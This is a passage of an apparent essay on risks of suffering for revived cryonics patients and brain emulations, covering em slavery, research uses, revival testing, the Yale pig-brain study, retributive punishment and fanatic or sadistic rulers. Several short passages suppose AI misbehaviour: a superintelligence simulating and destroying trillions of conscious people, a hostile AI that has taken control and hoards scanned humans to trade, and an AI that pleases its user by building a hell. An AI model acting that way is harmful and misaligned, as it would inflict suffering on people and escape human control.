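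Wages would then collapse. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson says the wage for a job would be the cost of running the hardware, plus each copy's share of the cost of training an em, plus whatever it takes to have two productive ems competing for the work. If training costs $1 million and there are a million copies, each copy's share is one dollar.

Most dead people would be worth very little in this economy. Alcor's *The Age of EM* (2017), an issue of its cryonics magazine devoted to Hanson's ideas, includes his forecast that most ems will be copies of the few hundred humans who are most productive in that world. An employer who can copy the best lawyer alive has no reason to copy an average one whose legal knowledge is three centuries out of date. Employers would also create few children. Hanson expects that early technology could not model how a young brain develops, and that children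 would be a poor investment even when it could. So employers would mainly use copies of talented living people instead of the dead.

Early on, though, employers would have fewer people to choose from. The first scanning methods would probably destroy the brain, and in an online discussion of reanimation, Hanson (1999) predicted that people would accept this for frozen brains before live ones. He therefore expected the first ems to come from cryonics patients. James Miller, an economist writing in Alcor's magazine, agrees that this could happen. He thinks hardly anyone else would volunteer, and that cryonics patients would probably adapt well to life as an em because they wanted so badly to go on living.

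If employers picked 300 people at random from a population of eight billion, each person would have about a one in 27 million chance of being picked. If they could use only a thousand preserved brains, each of those people would have a 30% chance. Hanson and Miller have willing patients in mind, and Hanson sees an opportunity, because copies of the first ems could earn a large share of future wealth. But an unscrupulous company would want the same brains and might not ask permission. It might also make millions of copies of anyone it chose, and all of them could suffer.

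The novelist David Brin points out in the same magazine that Hanson's forecast fails if another route to AI automates most jobs before ems arrive. That now looks likely, because AI programs already do a good deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated even a mouse's brain. An employer with capable software has little reason to enslave a human mind. This makes the substitution argument considerably stronger where people want labour, but not where they want a victim that can suffer.

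Even if human minds remained useful, enslaving them might not be profitable. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson imagines that an em costs $10 a year to run but earns $100 on the open market. A criminal who secretly copies one and forces it to work saves $90 a year. If competition pushes the wage down to $10, the criminal saves nothing. Hanson draws on the history of Russian serfdom, where landlords tied peasants to the land after new territory had made labour scarce. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) revived the general theory that landowners turn to coercion when labour is scarce and free workers are expensive.

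The historical evidence that scarce labour leads to coercion is mixed. Critics point out that the Black Death made labour scarce, yet serfdom declined afterwards (Naked Capitalism, *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion*, 2018). Scarcity gives landowners a motive for coercion, but it also gives peasants better offers elsewhere, and they can run away to take them. A revived mind running on its owner's computer could not escape, which makes the precedent less reassuring. Labour could also become scarce in the future. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that a civilisation with no other interest in the dead might revive them after a nuclear war or an asteroid strike had killed much of its population.

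The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) thinks most ems would effectively be slaves. He expects them to get little sympathy from people and little protection from the law. An owner could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and see how much they achieved. The owner could then threaten every other copy with horrible pain if it did any less. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, and without consciousness they could not suffer. If they would be conscious, his scenario is one of the worst in the literature.

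Hanson replies that threats work for simple tasks such as rowing a galley or picking cotton, but damage motivation in the complex jobs that most ems would do. In *Oarsman Pay Parable* he notes that slaves who worked as artisans were beaten less than field slaves and sometimes bought their freedom. Ems could also be difficult to supervise. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, calculated that a human owner who checked on a fast-running em once a day would leave it unsupervised for three or four years of its own time.

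Caplan argues in *Robin's Turing Test* that owners would choose docile minds because docile slaves are more profitable than ones that have to be tortured into obedience. This supports the substitution argument, since few of the dead would be among the most docile minds available. But an owner could find a docile mind by searching a collection of scans instead of designing one. A larger collection is more likely to contain someone suitable, and a simulated history that recorded everyone who had ever lived would be the largest collection possible.

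### Whom the argument leaves unprotected

If the substitution argument is right, particular dead people are safer, but there are no fewer victims overall. Suppose a tyrant wants a million slaves. If reviving people is easy, a thousand of the slaves might be people who died in the twenty-first century, but if creating people is easier, all million will be newly created. A million people are enslaved either way, though someone deciding whether to sign up for cryonics can reasonably take comfort from the difference.

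The amount of suffering could change if the new minds differed from those of the dead. A commenter on Caplan's post suggested that owners would copy people who enjoy servitude, and those slaves might suffer less than resentful people from the past. But a torturer who designed victims would presumably make them more sensitive to pain, so sparing the dead would leave the world worse than if the torturer had used them.

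The argument also fails when the resurrector will not accept a substitute. Someone who wants revenge on a particular man gains nothing by hurting a stranger, and a historian who wants a witness to the 2020s cannot design one without already knowing what the witness remembers. Either might pay the $40 million in the first row of the table, even when a new mind costs $1 million.

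## The case that studying resurrected humans would be useful

Research gives people a reason to want the real dead instead of newly made minds, and a researcher can do great harm without being cruel. In his 2022 essay, Story describes a case he calls Valuable Specimen. In the distant future, people can revive the frozen and are curious about twenty-first-century humans, but only a few have come through storage successfully. Researchers revive a woman and study her by barbaric methods. She becomes so miserable that she reasonably wants to kill herself, but they forbid it because she is too valuable to lose.

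The example depends on scarcity, because with thousands of survivors the researchers could let her die and look for a volunteer. But scarcity also gives them a reason to be careful with her, since she would be hard to replace. Story doesn't explain what the researchers hope to learn from the barbaric methods. Whether anyone would use such methods depends partly on whether they could learn the same things without hurting her.

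People might also be more likely to be revived if fewer are in storage. In the forum post *Cryonics wants to be small, or why should the future want you?*, AlexM imagines that people today find a few frozen *Homo habilis*, an extinct relative of modern humans, and know how to revive them. The revived would live in a comfortable zoo with plenty of food and no predators. AlexM thinks that even if there were millions of them, we would revive only a few dozen to study. If researchers wanted 50 people and had three million to choose from, each would have a one in 60,000 chance of revival, but with only 500 in storage the chance would be one in ten. AlexM concludes that people who want to come back should keep cryonics secret, though by the same arithmetic secrecy would greatly increase each person's chance of becoming a research subject.

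Another participant objected that we do not treat less able humans as we treat apes, citing US public spending on people with intellectual disabilities. AlexM's zoo is comfortable in any case, so even a society that saw resurrected people as animals might study them without hurting them.

### What the dead remember

A revived person could tell historians things that no record contains, such as what office workers in 2026 talked about over lunch or what everybody took for granted. Historians could learn most of this from an interview. The person would have to remember and answer, which for a human presumably requires being conscious, but they would not have to suffer. Pain would often make their answers unreliable, because someone in agony may say whatever they think will make it stop.

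If memories are physical structures in the brain, researchers with sufficiently advanced science might be able to read them directly from a scan, without waking anyone. Nobody knows whether this is possible. A single memory may depend on so many connections that the only practical way to learn what it contains is to let the brain remember it.

Written records would be a poor substitute for a resurrected person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) discusses a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it would probably make up an answer if a historian asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour inside the brain, would either recall the event or report that it could not. The diary contains far less information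 than the brain that produced it, so a historian who wants new facts about a dead person's life has a use for the brain, and possibly for the conscious person.

The interview could become cruel if the person refused to talk, as a dead politician might to keep a secret. A researcher who had the politician stored as a file could restart the interview a thousand times, using threats in some runs and kindness in others, and keep the most informative answers. The politician would feel real fear in the threatening runs, even though they would not remember it in later ones.

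Simulated history is more troubling, because the suffering may be part of what the researchers want to understand. Suppose they ask why some families left Ireland during the famine of the 1840s while their neighbours stayed. A model that represented each family by a few numbers could estimate how many would leave, but not show how a particular mother decided. A simulation detailed enough to show that would presumably include a mother who felt hunger. Tipler's resurrectors, who want total knowledge of the past, would face the same problem with every famine and war.

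### Testing a method of revival

Even people with good reasons for reviving the dead have to test their method, and the first patient could wake up in a terrible state. In *Revival of Alcor Patients*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (2018) tries to work out how the cryonics organisation Alcor could avoid this.

Asking revived patients how they felt would not be enough to establish whether the revival had worked. Merkle notes that if a patient reported feeling terrible and unlike themselves, the revival might have failed, or the patient might always have been inclined to say such things. A positive answer would also be weak evidence, because, as one respondent to the survey in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) observed, a faithful emulation of someone who had been enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would, by definition, still express enthusiasm.

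Merkle therefore wants to measure the brain itself. Tiny robots would record every nerve impulse in an animal's brain before preservation and again after revival. Researchers would build an emulation from each set of recordings and compare the two. Merkle thinks it would be wrong to test revival this way on a human, even a volunteer. The volunteer can consent beforehand, but if the revival goes wrong, the person who wakes up may be someone new who never consented. Society might also object to researchers creating a human life to test a procedure.

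Merkle's alternative stops before anyone wakes. A terminally ill volunteer agrees to carry the recording robots, and researchers use the recordings to build an emulation of the volunteer's brain. After the volunteer's legal death, staff preserve the body with the same imperfect methods that Alcor used on its existing patients. Researchers then make the repairs that require low temperature, scan the repaired brain, and build a second emulation from the scan, which they never run. They compare the two emulations as data and subtract the percentage difference from 100 to get what Merkle calls revival fidelity. To check that rewarming works, they warm isolated one-millimetre cubes of tissue, which are too small to feel anything.

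If this plan is workable, researchers could do much of the work on revival without a conscious subject. Merkle believes they can completely avoid the risk of an experimental revival that leaves somebody in anguish. But under his programme, they would still run some conscious minds before the technology was reliable. After succeeding with other primates, they would run emulations of healthy volunteers to perfect the method of building emulations from recordings. If a human emulation failed within seconds or minutes, they could erase it with the volunteer's prior consent. If it failed over several weeks or months, they would store it until somebody could restore it to mental health. The emulation could suffer badly during those months. The volunteer's consent also seems no better here than in the experiment Merkle rejects, since a faulty emulation might equally be a new person who never consented.

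A high fidelity score also would not rule out serious errors. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so a score of 99.9% could leave 100 billion of them wrong. Those errors might make the patient forget some old phone numbers or leave them in constant pain. Researchers could not tell which by comparing two files unless they already knew what the connections do. Merkle accepts that Alcor may eventually have to go ahead with a score well below 100%. He expects the result to be a healthy patient with some amnesia, and the first revival would test that.

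Still, suffering would be a sign of failure in this research, and nobody would gain much by prolonging it. The greater danger is that someone might skip Merkle's precautions. Robots that can record every nerve impulse would be slow and expensive to develop, and an unscrupulous organisation might find it quicker to thaw a few dozen patients with no living relatives and see what happened.

### Models of the human mind

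Some research would require suffering because it studies suffering. Zanichelli and colleagues report that clinicians see brain emulation as a way to test neurological and psychiatric treatments quickly. To find out whether a drug relieves despair or pain, researchers have to give it to someone who is in despair or pain. Trials today also enrol people who are suffering, but they were already ill and may benefit. A laboratory could give a healthy emulation a disease, measure what happened, and restore the emulation to its original state for the next trial.

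Such trials would matter most to a civilisation whose members still had brains like ours, but an AI might want to understand human minds for a different reason. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes what he calls mind crime, in which an AI wrongs conscious minds inside its own computation. To understand human psychology and society, a superintelligent AI might create trillions of simulated people detailed enough to be conscious. It might put them in simulated environments, expose them to stimuli and study their reactions. Once it had learned what it could, it might destroy them, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. People outside might not notice, because all of this would happen within the AI.

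An AI might simulate humans without being hostile to them. *Law without law* (2017), a paper mainly about the foundations of physics, raises the related worry that an AI built to answer questions might have reason to simulate trillions of humans, so that most human beings would be "doomed simulations". For example, a government might ask how voters would respond to a new tax, and the AI might find that simulating the voters gave the most accurate answer.

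Preserved brains would be more useful to an AI while it was still developing its theory of human minds. It would need real brains to check the theory against, because people invented from a mistaken theory would only repeat its mistakes. Once it had a good theory, it could invent its subjects, as in the substitution argument, so most of the victims would probably not be resurrected humans.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a recent forum memo, mentions a gentler version of this use, in which emulations provide a "ground truth" for human values. An AI that was unsure what people wanted could ask the emulations without hurting them. But a thorough AI might also want to know what people would choose in terrible situations, and might not trust their guesses. The memo leaves aside whether emulations would have moral status, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics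 and consciousness out of their technical report. These limits are reasonable, but they mean that some of the most recent work on the uses of emulation does not consider what the emulation might feel.

The AI's interest might also be temporary. Understanding human psychology is most useful to an AI that still has to persuade, outwit or serve living humans. An AI that had taken control of everything would have little human behaviour left to predict, so it would have little reason to study humans unless it was curious or expected to meet somebody else who wanted the information.

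### Keeping humans to trade

Some people worry that a hostile AI would revive or scan cryonics patients to trade them. It might expect to meet another AI, or an alien civilisation, that would buy detailed information about humans or the humans themselves. Storing a mind as a file would take a small fraction of such an AI's resources, so even a small chance of a sale could make it worthwhile.

Storing a file hurts nobody, but selling it could, depending on the buyer. A buyer who cared about humans would probably pay more for people in good condition and treat them kindly, which might be the best outcome those people could get. A buyer who wanted data might run the files in whatever way produced the most data. The seller could sell copies to both, so a person bought by someone kind could still have copies in the hands of other buyers.

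One reply is that living brains would be easier to use than preserved ones. Preservation destroys some of the brain's structure, which the AI would have to reconstruct, whereas it could scan billions of undamaged living brains. This is a good reason to think that an AI would not look for cryonics patients first, but it is less reassuring to somebody choosing between preservation and cremation. If the AI arrives after that person's death and decides to take everyone it can, it could take them if they had been preserved but not if they had been cremated. And if it arrives in 2200, preserved brains from 2026 might be worth repairing, because living people could not tell a buyer much about life in 2026.

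People alive then might also foresee this and choose to die first, although a capable AI would avoid warning them. People in storage can only depend on staff to follow any instructions they left to destroy their brains in certain circumstances.

### Whether an unconscious model would do

A civilisation that could rebuild a brain would already know a lot about brains, which suggests that it could learn what it wanted without making anyone suffer. Just as engineers can simulate a car crash on a computer, researchers could answer some questions from records and others with a model of one part of the brain. To predict how a whole person would behave, they might use a program that felt nothing. On this view, science needs fewer suffering subjects as it improves, so a society advanced enough to carry out the experiment in Valuable Specimen would have no reason to do so.

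Records show only how a system responded to the inputs it happened to receive. Merkle illustrates this with a simple electronic component that has three inputs and switches on when at least two of them are on. Even after watching for a long time, an observer who never sees the third input on together with just one of the others will conclude that the third input does nothing and that the component needs both of the first two. To discover the mistake, somebody has to send in a signal that had not occurred naturally. Merkle thinks researchers might have to do the same with a brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that passive recordings are often not enough to build an accurate model. For example, a woman who was never in extreme danger leaves no recording of how her brain handles it, so researchers who want to know may have to frighten her or an accurate model of her.

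Partial models avoid this problem for some questions, such as how the retina detects edges. But scientists do not know how much of a brain it takes to feel pain, so a model of a large part of one might be able to suffer even if it could not speak.

Whether a model of a whole person could be unconscious depends partly on what kind of model it is. A program that only imitates a person, like a language model trained on a diary, might feel nothing and still be convincing in many ordinary situations. But it would be less reliable in unfamiliar situations, which are often the ones researchers most want to learn about.

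Some philosophers doubt that even an accurate emulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious. According to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, while a duplicate shares the relevant physical properties and causal processes. A simulated brain might therefore feel no pain, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. If so, researchers could run any number of emulations, including Bostrom's trillions of simulated people, without harming anyone. The woman in Valuable Specimen would still suffer if the researchers had revived her own brain.

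David Chalmers defends the opposite view, which *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) describes as the principle of organisational invariance. It holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained causal structure have the same mental states, whatever they are made of. Many specialists accept the weaker claim that computers could be conscious. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 66 participants gave a median probability of 90% that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. A careful researcher could not ignore the possibility that an emulation would be conscious, although the 90% figure is not the probability for any particular emulation.

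Chalmers's principle makes it hard to predict a mind in detail without running it. Suppose researchers want to know how a dead woman would react to hearing that her children had died. A crude model can predict that she would cry. To predict her exact words, and what she would be saying a month later, a model might have to track how her memories, attention and grief affected one another. If it reproduced all the relevant causes in her brain, it would grieve as she would, and the researchers would have made her suffer by trying to predict her reaction.

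It is not clear how much detail a model can include before this happens. Astronomers predict eclipses without following every atom in the Moon, so an accurate prediction does not always need a complete copy. But the only known way to find out what some computer programs will do is to run them, and parts of human thought may be like that. Predicting without a complete copy is most likely to work for questions about people in general, such as how many would support a tax, and least likely to work for detailed questions about one person. Researchers would also most need the real dead for those detailed questions, although many are historical questions that an interview could answer.

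Researchers with better science could also use more subjects if each one cost little. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one person in 10,000. Researchers need about 30,000 subjects to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would struggle to recruit that many people for a painful trial, but they could run that many emulations if computing was cheap enough. Thirty thousand copies of one man would mostly show how the drug affected him, so they would want 30,000 different brains, which a large collection of scanned dead people would supply.

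Researchers also might not know that they were causing harm. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a review of the field, discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning of a "suffering explosion", in which people create huge numbers of conscious systems without being able to tell what those systems feel. A partial model without language could not report being in pain, and a researcher who was sure that models felt nothing might dismiss an emulated human's report as an accurate imitation.

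### The pig brains at Yale

Scientists have already had to decide how far to restore a dead brain. For *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (2019), Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues obtained the heads of pigs slaughtered for food. Four hours after death, they connected the isolated brains to a system called BrainEx, which pumped a blood substitute through them in pulses at body temperature for six hours. The fluid carried oxygen and drugs to protect the cells. The team used about 300 brains to develop the system and run the final study, in which 32 brains were treated with the finished version. For comparison, they pumped a simpler fluid through some brains and left others untreated.

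The treated brains resumed consuming oxygen and glucose, their blood vessels widened in response to a drug, and their immune cells reacted to an injected bacterial toxin. Individual neurons in slices cut from the hippocampus could still fire. But electrodes on the surface of the whole brains recorded no organised electrical activity of the kind associated with awareness.

In case such activity returned, the researchers monitored the electrodes throughout, kept anaesthetics ready and were prepared to cool the brain to suppress it. According to Yale's account in Medical Xpress, *Scientists restore some functions in a pig's brain hours after death* (2019), everyone had agreed in advance not to go ahead with experiments involving revived activity across the whole brain without clear ethical standards and institutional oversight. The fluid also contained drugs that block neural activity, which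 may partly explain why the electrodes detected no activity across the whole brain. Vrselja and colleagues washed these drugs out of the slices before testing the neurons.

The BrainEx experiments support the view that researchers can learn a great deal from a dead brain without a conscious subject. The team studied blood flow, cell death and metabolism, none of which required the pig to wake up. But they could not determine whether awareness was recoverable without risking its return. They write that longer experiments would be needed to find out whether the system can restore activity across the whole brain. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported that they planned such experiments to test whether the brains could regain consciousness, and intended to suppress it quickly if they did. Future researchers trying to revive people would want to answer the same question, but their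 goal would be to restore consciousness.

The experiment also shows that the usual protections may not cover a subject that is already dead. Yale's animal research committee did not have to oversee the work, because the researchers used no live animals. They took precautions anyway. Merkle points out that the law permits research on donated human remains and hardly restricts what people may do with data describing a human mind. If that were still true when revival became possible, a preserved person might have fewer protections than a living research subject just before an experiment made them conscious.

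### Sandberg's principle and who would enforce it

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of assuming the most: when nobody can tell whether a computer model is conscious, people should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. For example, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, researchers should not pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems, and says that suffering in a human emulation is as bad as suffering in a human.

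The principle would rule out a computer version of Valuable Specimen, even if the researchers doubted that their subject felt anything. It is less clear how the principle applies to a partial model, or to a program that predicts a person's behaviour by other means. Researchers studying pain could not use virtual painkillers to prevent suffering, and removing the pain system would make the emulation less like the person they wanted to study.

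Sandberg also expects the first human emulations to be faulty. Researchers might have a duty to look after the brain-damaged ones and might not be allowed to switch them off. MercatorNet quotes him as saying this could leave society with many emulation "patients". He opposes treating early subjects as expendable: "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses," he says in Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*. But keeping a faulty emulation running to care for it could put it in a trap situation. Pausing it would at least stop its suffering while researchers looked for a repair.

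He leaves open whether an emulation could volunteer for a very painful or even lethal experiment if researchers deleted the suffering copy afterwards and restored a backup. The restored person would remember agreeing but not the pain. However, an hour-long experiment repeated a thousand times would still cause a thousand hours of pain. The copies might also change their minds once the experiment started, and if they could not stop it, their earlier consent would be a poor justification for continuing.

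A precautionary rule protects emulations only if somebody enforces it. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Bartlomiej Chomanski (2022) compares creating an emulation to accepting a genie's offer. The genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a person, but will implant a device that lets Balthasar change that person's mood, intelligence or personality, or kill them, at the press of a button. Balthasar could accept if everyone always acted justly, but accepting would be wrong if people enjoyed hurting others. Chomanski argues that in a world of ordinary people, whether Balthasar may accept depends largely on what would stop him from abusing his power.

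Chomanski finds little solid evidence about how well ethics committees, the obvious safeguard, protect research subjects today. Their members are also the same kind of imperfect people as the researchers. Existing committees may not be suited to new kinds of subject either. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) deals with clumps of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory, and includes a section on why existing oversight falls short. It also covers what donors should know about how researchers might use their cells. People who donate a whole brain for preservation have even more reason to want this information, since the researchers who use it may not be born yet.

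Chomanski proposes letting emulations earn money and pay competing companies to protect them, or choose which country to belong to. A company that neglected its clients would lose them to a rival, so emulations would not have to rely on anyone's kindness. This might work for an emulation with a job and a way to contact the outside world. The woman in Valuable Specimen has neither, and her captors have a strong reason to keep protection companies away from her. Chomanski expects such companies to look for secret laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use, because each mistreated emulation would be a potential customer. He also suggests that people who expect to survive as emulations could sign a protection contract beforehand. A cryonics patient's company would have to stay in business until the revival, which might be centuries away.

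## Punishment, cruelty and threats as reasons to hurt particular people

A researcher who hurts a revived person wants information and would probably accept a painless way of getting it, but someone who wants revenge wants the victim to suffer, and may not accept a substitute victim. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018), a survey of how the future could contain suffering on an astronomical scale, lists sadism, hatred of a rival group, the wish to punish wrongdoing, and the use of threats as motives for deliberate harm. These motives often occur together, and war tends to strengthen all of them, but they differ in how much it matters who the victim is.

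### Punishing people for what used to be normal

People have punished corpses, which cannot feel punishment the way a resurrected person would. In 897, Pope Stephen VI had the body of an earlier pope, Formosus, dug up and put on trial. In 1661, the restored English monarchy hanged and beheaded the corpse of Oliver Cromwell, who had died more than two years before.

Cromwell's enemies accused him of something that many people of his own time considered a crime, but future judges might punish people for acts that few of their contemporaries thought wrong. In *Survey*, an online discussion that asked for the worst plausible outcomes of successful cryonics, one participant imagined waking in a society that sees some ordinary activity of our century as we see slave-owning. A court tries the patient for eating meat or stepping on insects, uses the patient's own memories as evidence, and sentences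 the patient to endless imprisonment in a simulated hell. In another participant's story, the court has already condemned the patient's whole generation for nearly ruining the planet, and keeps the few it revives in a zoo.

Someone could reach such a verdict sincerely. Suppose that people in the twenty-fourth century believe a chicken's pain matters as much as a human's. They would see factory farming as an enormous atrocity, and might blame everyone who paid for it. Suppose they also accept retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve punishment and that their suffering is good in itself. Once these people can resurrect the dead, leaving the guilty dead could look like letting them escape punishment.

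The argument that punishing the dead does no good would not persuade people who believe in retribution. Immanuel Kant, the best-known philosophical defender of retribution, argued that if the inhabitants of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they should first execute the last murderer in their prison. The execution would protect nobody, but Kant thought justice required it.

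Each step towards punishing the meat eater is a moral conviction, and many people would call the concern for chickens progress. The moral maturation thesis depends on concern for victims growing while the wish to punish shrinks, but that concern can make people more eager to punish. The more seriously people take the wrong done to slaves, the angrier they may be with slave owners. A participant in *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* thought that some people would want to see a slaveholder tortured if one were alive today, and feared that a later civilisation might feel the same about meat eaters or people who had not been altruistic enough.

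### The case against retribution

Most retributivists believe punishment should have limits. Kant wanted murderers executed, but without any mistreatment that would degrade the humanity in them, which rules out torture. Retributivists also generally think punishment should be proportionate to the crime. If a crime did a finite amount of harm, the offender will eventually have suffered everything they deserve, and any further suffering would be undeserved. Thomas Aquinas defended eternal punishment by arguing that a sin against an infinite God is infinitely grave, but a secular court could hardly use that argument to punish people for eating chicken.

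Proportionate punishment would rule out an eternal sentence but still allow a terrible one. If a man ate 2,000 factory-farmed chickens that each lived for six weeks, the chickens lived 84,000 days in total. A court that demanded a day of misery for each of those days would sentence him to 230 years. On a computer that ran his mind at 10,000 times normal speed, he would serve the sentence in just over eight days. A fairer court would give him a much shorter sentence, because it would divide the blame between him, the farmers, the shops and the people who shared his meals.

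The man could also plead ignorance. That defence works better for a medieval peasant, who may never have heard anyone argue against eating meat, than for someone in a rich country today who has heard the arguments and ignored them. But people take most of their moral views from those around them, and the judges would probably have eaten meat if they had been born in 1980. Perry's view that all wrongdoing has causes outside the wrongdoer would completely excuse the man and every other criminal.

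A retributivist who wants to punish scanned or reconstructed minds has to accept something like the pattern view of identity, because if an exact copy is a new person, it is innocent of the original's crimes. Even on the pattern view, the memories of a mind built from records would be poor evidence of its guilt. If the software filled a gap in a dead woman's records with a guess that she had once beaten her dog, the reconstructed woman would remember doing it and might sincerely confess.

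The Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids holding anyone guilty of an act that was not a crime when they committed it. If that rule survived and covered revived people, no court could convict them of having legally eaten meat in their first lives. But judges have found ways around this principle when the wrong seemed great enough. Defence lawyers at Nuremberg objected that no law had made waging aggressive war a punishable crime. The judges answered that the attackers must have known they were doing wrong and that it would be unjust to leave them unpunished. A future prosecutor could say much the same about people who ate meat after seeing footage of factory farms. An explicit amnesty for everything done before revival would be safer, and so would an absolute ban on torture as a punishment, which would protect even the guilty.

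One participant in *Survey* thought the story of the condemned generation needed too many things to be true at once. Future people would have to hold individuals responsible for their generation's crimes, consider those crimes bad enough to deserve such harsh treatment, and give criminals no rights, among other conditions. If there were five independent conditions, each with a one in five chance, the chance of all five holding would be about one in 3,000. However, a single outlook could produce several of them together. If the first had a one in five chance, and each of the rest was 60% likely once the earlier ones held, the chance of all five would be about one in 39.

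### Fanatics and the wish for a hell

Fanaticism is an outlook of that kind. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a recent essay, identifies it by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Most people want some retribution, but only against a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and they do not want the suffering to be extreme or permanent. Fanatics may abandon both limits, believing that everyone who disagrees with them deserves punishment and that those they see as irredeemable deserve it forever.

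The essay reports an online survey that tried to measure how many people would support this. It recruited 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met its inclusion criteria. One item stated that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Respondents counted as supporters only if they agreed, chose "forever" when asked separately how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people today) deserved this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

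These figures probably overstate how many people would build a hell. Questions about abstract hypotheticals get unreliable answers, many respondents contradicted themselves, and people paid for each online survey have a reason to click quickly. Someone who supports the idea in a survey might also be horrified to see it carried out. But the results suggest that some people who aren't sadists also want a hell. Support for creating one had a correlation of only 0.25 with a measure of sadism, which would account for about 6% of the variation. Its correlations with several measures of fanaticism were slightly higher, at 0.26 to 0.37.

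Religious fanatics might want to resurrect the dead because the scriptures of Christianity and Islam describe a hell that holds people who have died. Anyone trying to make those descriptions literally true would need to bring those people back. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* states that no serious theologian is known to have proposed this, and most believers would consider it blasphemous, since both religions leave judgment to God. Many Christians also believe that God will eventually save everyone or that the damned simply cease to exist. The danger comes from people who misread their own religion, or from an AI built to please such a person. An AI that prioritised confirming its user's beliefs over the truth might create both a paradise and a hell to match the afterlife the user expected.

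Secular fanatics could do something similar to traitors or class enemies. Most respondents in the Chinese sample were atheists or agnostics, and their support for a hell was among the highest. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who is known for a compassionate view of human behaviour, opens a book by describing his fantasy of making Hitler suffer. Many decent people would recognise the feeling. A society that had Hitler's brain in storage would be tempted to punish him, and once it had built the means to do so, it might use them on others.

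For any of this to happen, fanatics would have to control resurrection technology, and nobody else could be both able and willing to stop them. They currently control only a small fraction of the world's economy, and their contempt for evidence makes it harder for them to develop advanced technology, though they can steal it. But they would not need to rule the world. Perry expects others to step in before a torturer gets very far, yet North Korea's neighbours have left its prison camps alone, partly because its weapons make intervention too dangerous. Rebellion is not much more reliable. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and it took foreign invasions to remove the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A regime whose AI watched every citizen would be even harder to overthrow.

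Time to think might not change fanatics' minds either. Some philosophers hope that humanity will deliberate for a long time before making irreversible choices, but *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* warns that people who believe it is morally good to make wrongdoers suffer may still believe it at the end. The useful protections therefore come earlier, and include preventing coups, guarding advanced AI against theft, and limiting who can obtain enough computing power to run large numbers of minds. Strict control over brain scans would also help, since an isolated regime cannot torture a copy of someone whose scan it has never obtained, though it could still try to reconstruct that person from public records.

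### Cruel rulers

Some people hurt others because they enjoy it. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, examine what such people might do with advanced technology. They define malevolence as high levels of at least some of the four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). People have these traits to different degrees. For example, many people enjoy seeing a political opponent embarrassed, but few enjoy watching torture.

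Some of those few have ruled large countries. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. After the 1944 attempt to assassinate him, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and the executions filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, he had the film shown again and again.

Althaus and Baumann suggest that malevolent people may be more common among political, military and business leaders than in the general population, because they badly want power and their traits can help them get it. Political instability helps them too, because anyone who hesitates to murder or betray is at a disadvantage when rivals are killing each other. Other people are also bad at recognising them. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but did not think he himself was wrong to trust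 Stalin. The most dangerous have enough self-control to stay out of prison and away from psychiatrists, so studies of convicts may miss them.

It is harder to show how much damage their personalities caused, because historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and power can make people worse. Althaus and Baumann concede that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities. Still, Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm, so a leader's character seems to matter. Personality and ideology can also combine. According to *What is malevolence?*, a later essay, dark traits are compatible with moral convictions, so a ruler could enjoy torturing resurrected people and sincerely believe that they deserved it. *Understanding Sadism* describes the public tortures of ancient Rome and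 medieval Europe as a tribal or retributive form of sadism.

A sadist without a grievance has no particular reason to target the dead. *Understanding Sadism* points to criminals who tortured total strangers, and a sadist of that kind could design new victims instead of reviving dead people. But he might find the dead easier to obtain. The person who started the discussion in *Survey* imagined a rich sadist who chose cryonics patients because living people were harder to obtain for legal or practical reasons. The same person thought it 10, perhaps 100, times more likely that a well-meaning scientist would put a patient through a thousand unpleasant years of failed repairs.

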